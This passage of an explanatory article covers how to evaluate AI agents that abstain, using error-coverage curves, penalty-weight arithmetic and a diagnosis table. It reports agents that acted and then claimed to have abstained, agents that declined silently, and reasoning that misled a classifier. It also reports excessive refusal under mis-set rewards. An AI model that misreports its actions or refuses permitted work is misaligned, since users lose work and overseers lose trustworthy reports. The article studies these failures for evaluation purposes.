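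A curve of error against coverage adds more detail. To draw it, the evaluator has the agent attempt tasks in order of its confidence, highest first, and records the error rate as coverage increases. With a perfect ranking of the mixed set, the error rate stays at 5% up to 40% coverage, then climbs to 44% at full coverage. On the hard set, it is 70% throughout, so the curves distinguish the two zeros.

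On such a curve, the agent should stop when it can expect to lose points on the next task, even if its attempts so far still average a gain. At λ = 4, attempts break even at an error rate of 20%. On the mixed set, the average error rate at 50% coverage is 18%, but the agent would earn only 5 points there, compared with 30 at 40% coverage, because the last ten attempts lose 25.

*Knowing When to Quit* traces a similar curve by varying the reward for abstaining. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of 0.8 for abstaining gives the same break-even probability as λ = 4. On olympiad mathematics, the Qwen2.5 model was right 43% of the time when it answered every problem. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method.

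At those accuracies and λ = 4, Qwen2.5 would earn 10 × (0.91 − 0.09 × 4) = 5.5 points per 100 problems with the new method and lose 2.5 with the alternative. An evaluator who had only the alternative would have concluded that abstaining on every problem was better than answering at that coverage, although the same model could earn points by answering selectively with the new method.

### Read the records

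Records can quickly rule out some explanations, as the tool calls did for KellyBench's penny bettor and the agents that placed no bets.

An agent's stated reason is weaker evidence. Suppose the idle agent writes "too risky" on every task. That is true of every task in the hard set and of 60 in the mixed set, so the statement doesn't distinguish the two zeros. It also doesn't show that the agent weighed the risk. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* examined 100 of the models' responses to the science questions and found expected-value calculations in only four.

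Agents may also misreport what they did. In 115 runs of AgentAbstain (2.6% of those where abstaining was correct), the agent acted and then claimed to have abstained. In another 17.8%, it did not act but never told the user it was declining. An evaluator who read only the final message would misclassify many of these runs, so Liu and colleagues also checked the tool calls for actions that changed something.

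Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to classify the records, and gave it only the tool calls and outputs because they found that the tested models' written reasoning misled it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the project's history in 64% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, compared with 31% of its other runs. It also tried to reproduce the bug before editing more often (49%, compared with 30%). Such checks are better evidence of a considered decision than a statement of caution is.

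An agent that notices a reason to stop does not always stop. When prompted only to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of cases but left the code alone in 65.5%.

An evaluator can test an agent's stated reason for stopping by removing the obstacle and running the task again. For example, if the agent said it lacked permission, the evaluator can grant permission. If the agent still stops, it had some other reason or would have stopped regardless.

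### Compare the reward with the real costs

The tests so far can show that abstaining scores best under the reward, but not that the reward is right.

To check the reward, the designer needs three estimates in the same units. Let $V$ be the value of a success, $C$ the full harm of a failed attempt, and $M$ the harm of leaving the task undone. Acting is better than abstaining when

$$pV - (1-p)C > -M.$$

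Solving for $p$ gives a break-even probability of $(C-M)/(V+C)$. The penalty weight that produces this threshold is

$$\lambda = \frac{C-M}{V+M}.$$

If a success is worth 10 units, a failure does 40 units of harm, and an undone task does no harm, λ should be 4. The agent on the hard set is then right to abstain.

Suppose instead that a failure does 10 units of harm and leaving the task undone does 5, perhaps because a deadline passes. The correct λ is now 5/15, or 0.33, and the break-even probability is 0.25. The agent should attempt every hard task, because an attempt loses 4 on average and abstaining loses 5. An agent trained at λ = 4 will still abstain because its reward is mis-set, and the earlier tests will show that abstaining is its best policy. A designer who counted the harm from failures correctly but forgot the harm from leaving the task undone would set λ at 1, and the agent would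 still abstain.

These harms are often hard to estimate, so it helps to translate λ into a failure rate, as Knox and colleagues did for driving rewards. A penalty weight of 4 means the system should act only if it would fail at most once in five attempts. If employers are already satisfied with people who fail at the job three times in ten, the penalty is probably too high.

A single λ may also be wrong for some tasks. An agent that writes reports and transfers money should need more confidence to make a transfer than to write a report. Yet in Liu and colleagues' tests, the models' responses counted as refusals about equally often for tasks that changed something (63.0%) and tasks that only asked for information (62.0%).

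### From test results to a remedy

| Test results | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An idle agent gets credit that the designer did not intend | Scoring artefact | Correct the scorer, then repeat the other tests |
| No active policy within the agent's ability beats inaction; forced attempts fall short of break-even; λ matches the real costs | Correct abstention | None, but test again when the agent improves |
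| The same results, but λ is higher than the real costs justify | Mis-set reward | Recalculate λ and retrain |
| Forced attempts clear break-even on tasks that the agent can recognise; an agent restarted from an active policy keeps acting and scores higher | Learning trap | Keep the reward and change the training, for example by phasing in the penalty |
| Forced attempts clear break-even on some tasks, but the agent cannot tell which | Correct abstention, given what the agent can tell | Improve its confidence estimates, then let it attempt the tasks that clear break-even |
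| Forced attempts fail, but people or similar agents succeed | Undecided: the agent may lack ability or practice | Train it with demonstrations or in a simulator, then force it to act again |
| Coverage does not change when the prompt states a different λ | Undecided: the model may be ignoring the stated penalty | Ask for a confidence and apply the break-even rule outside the model |
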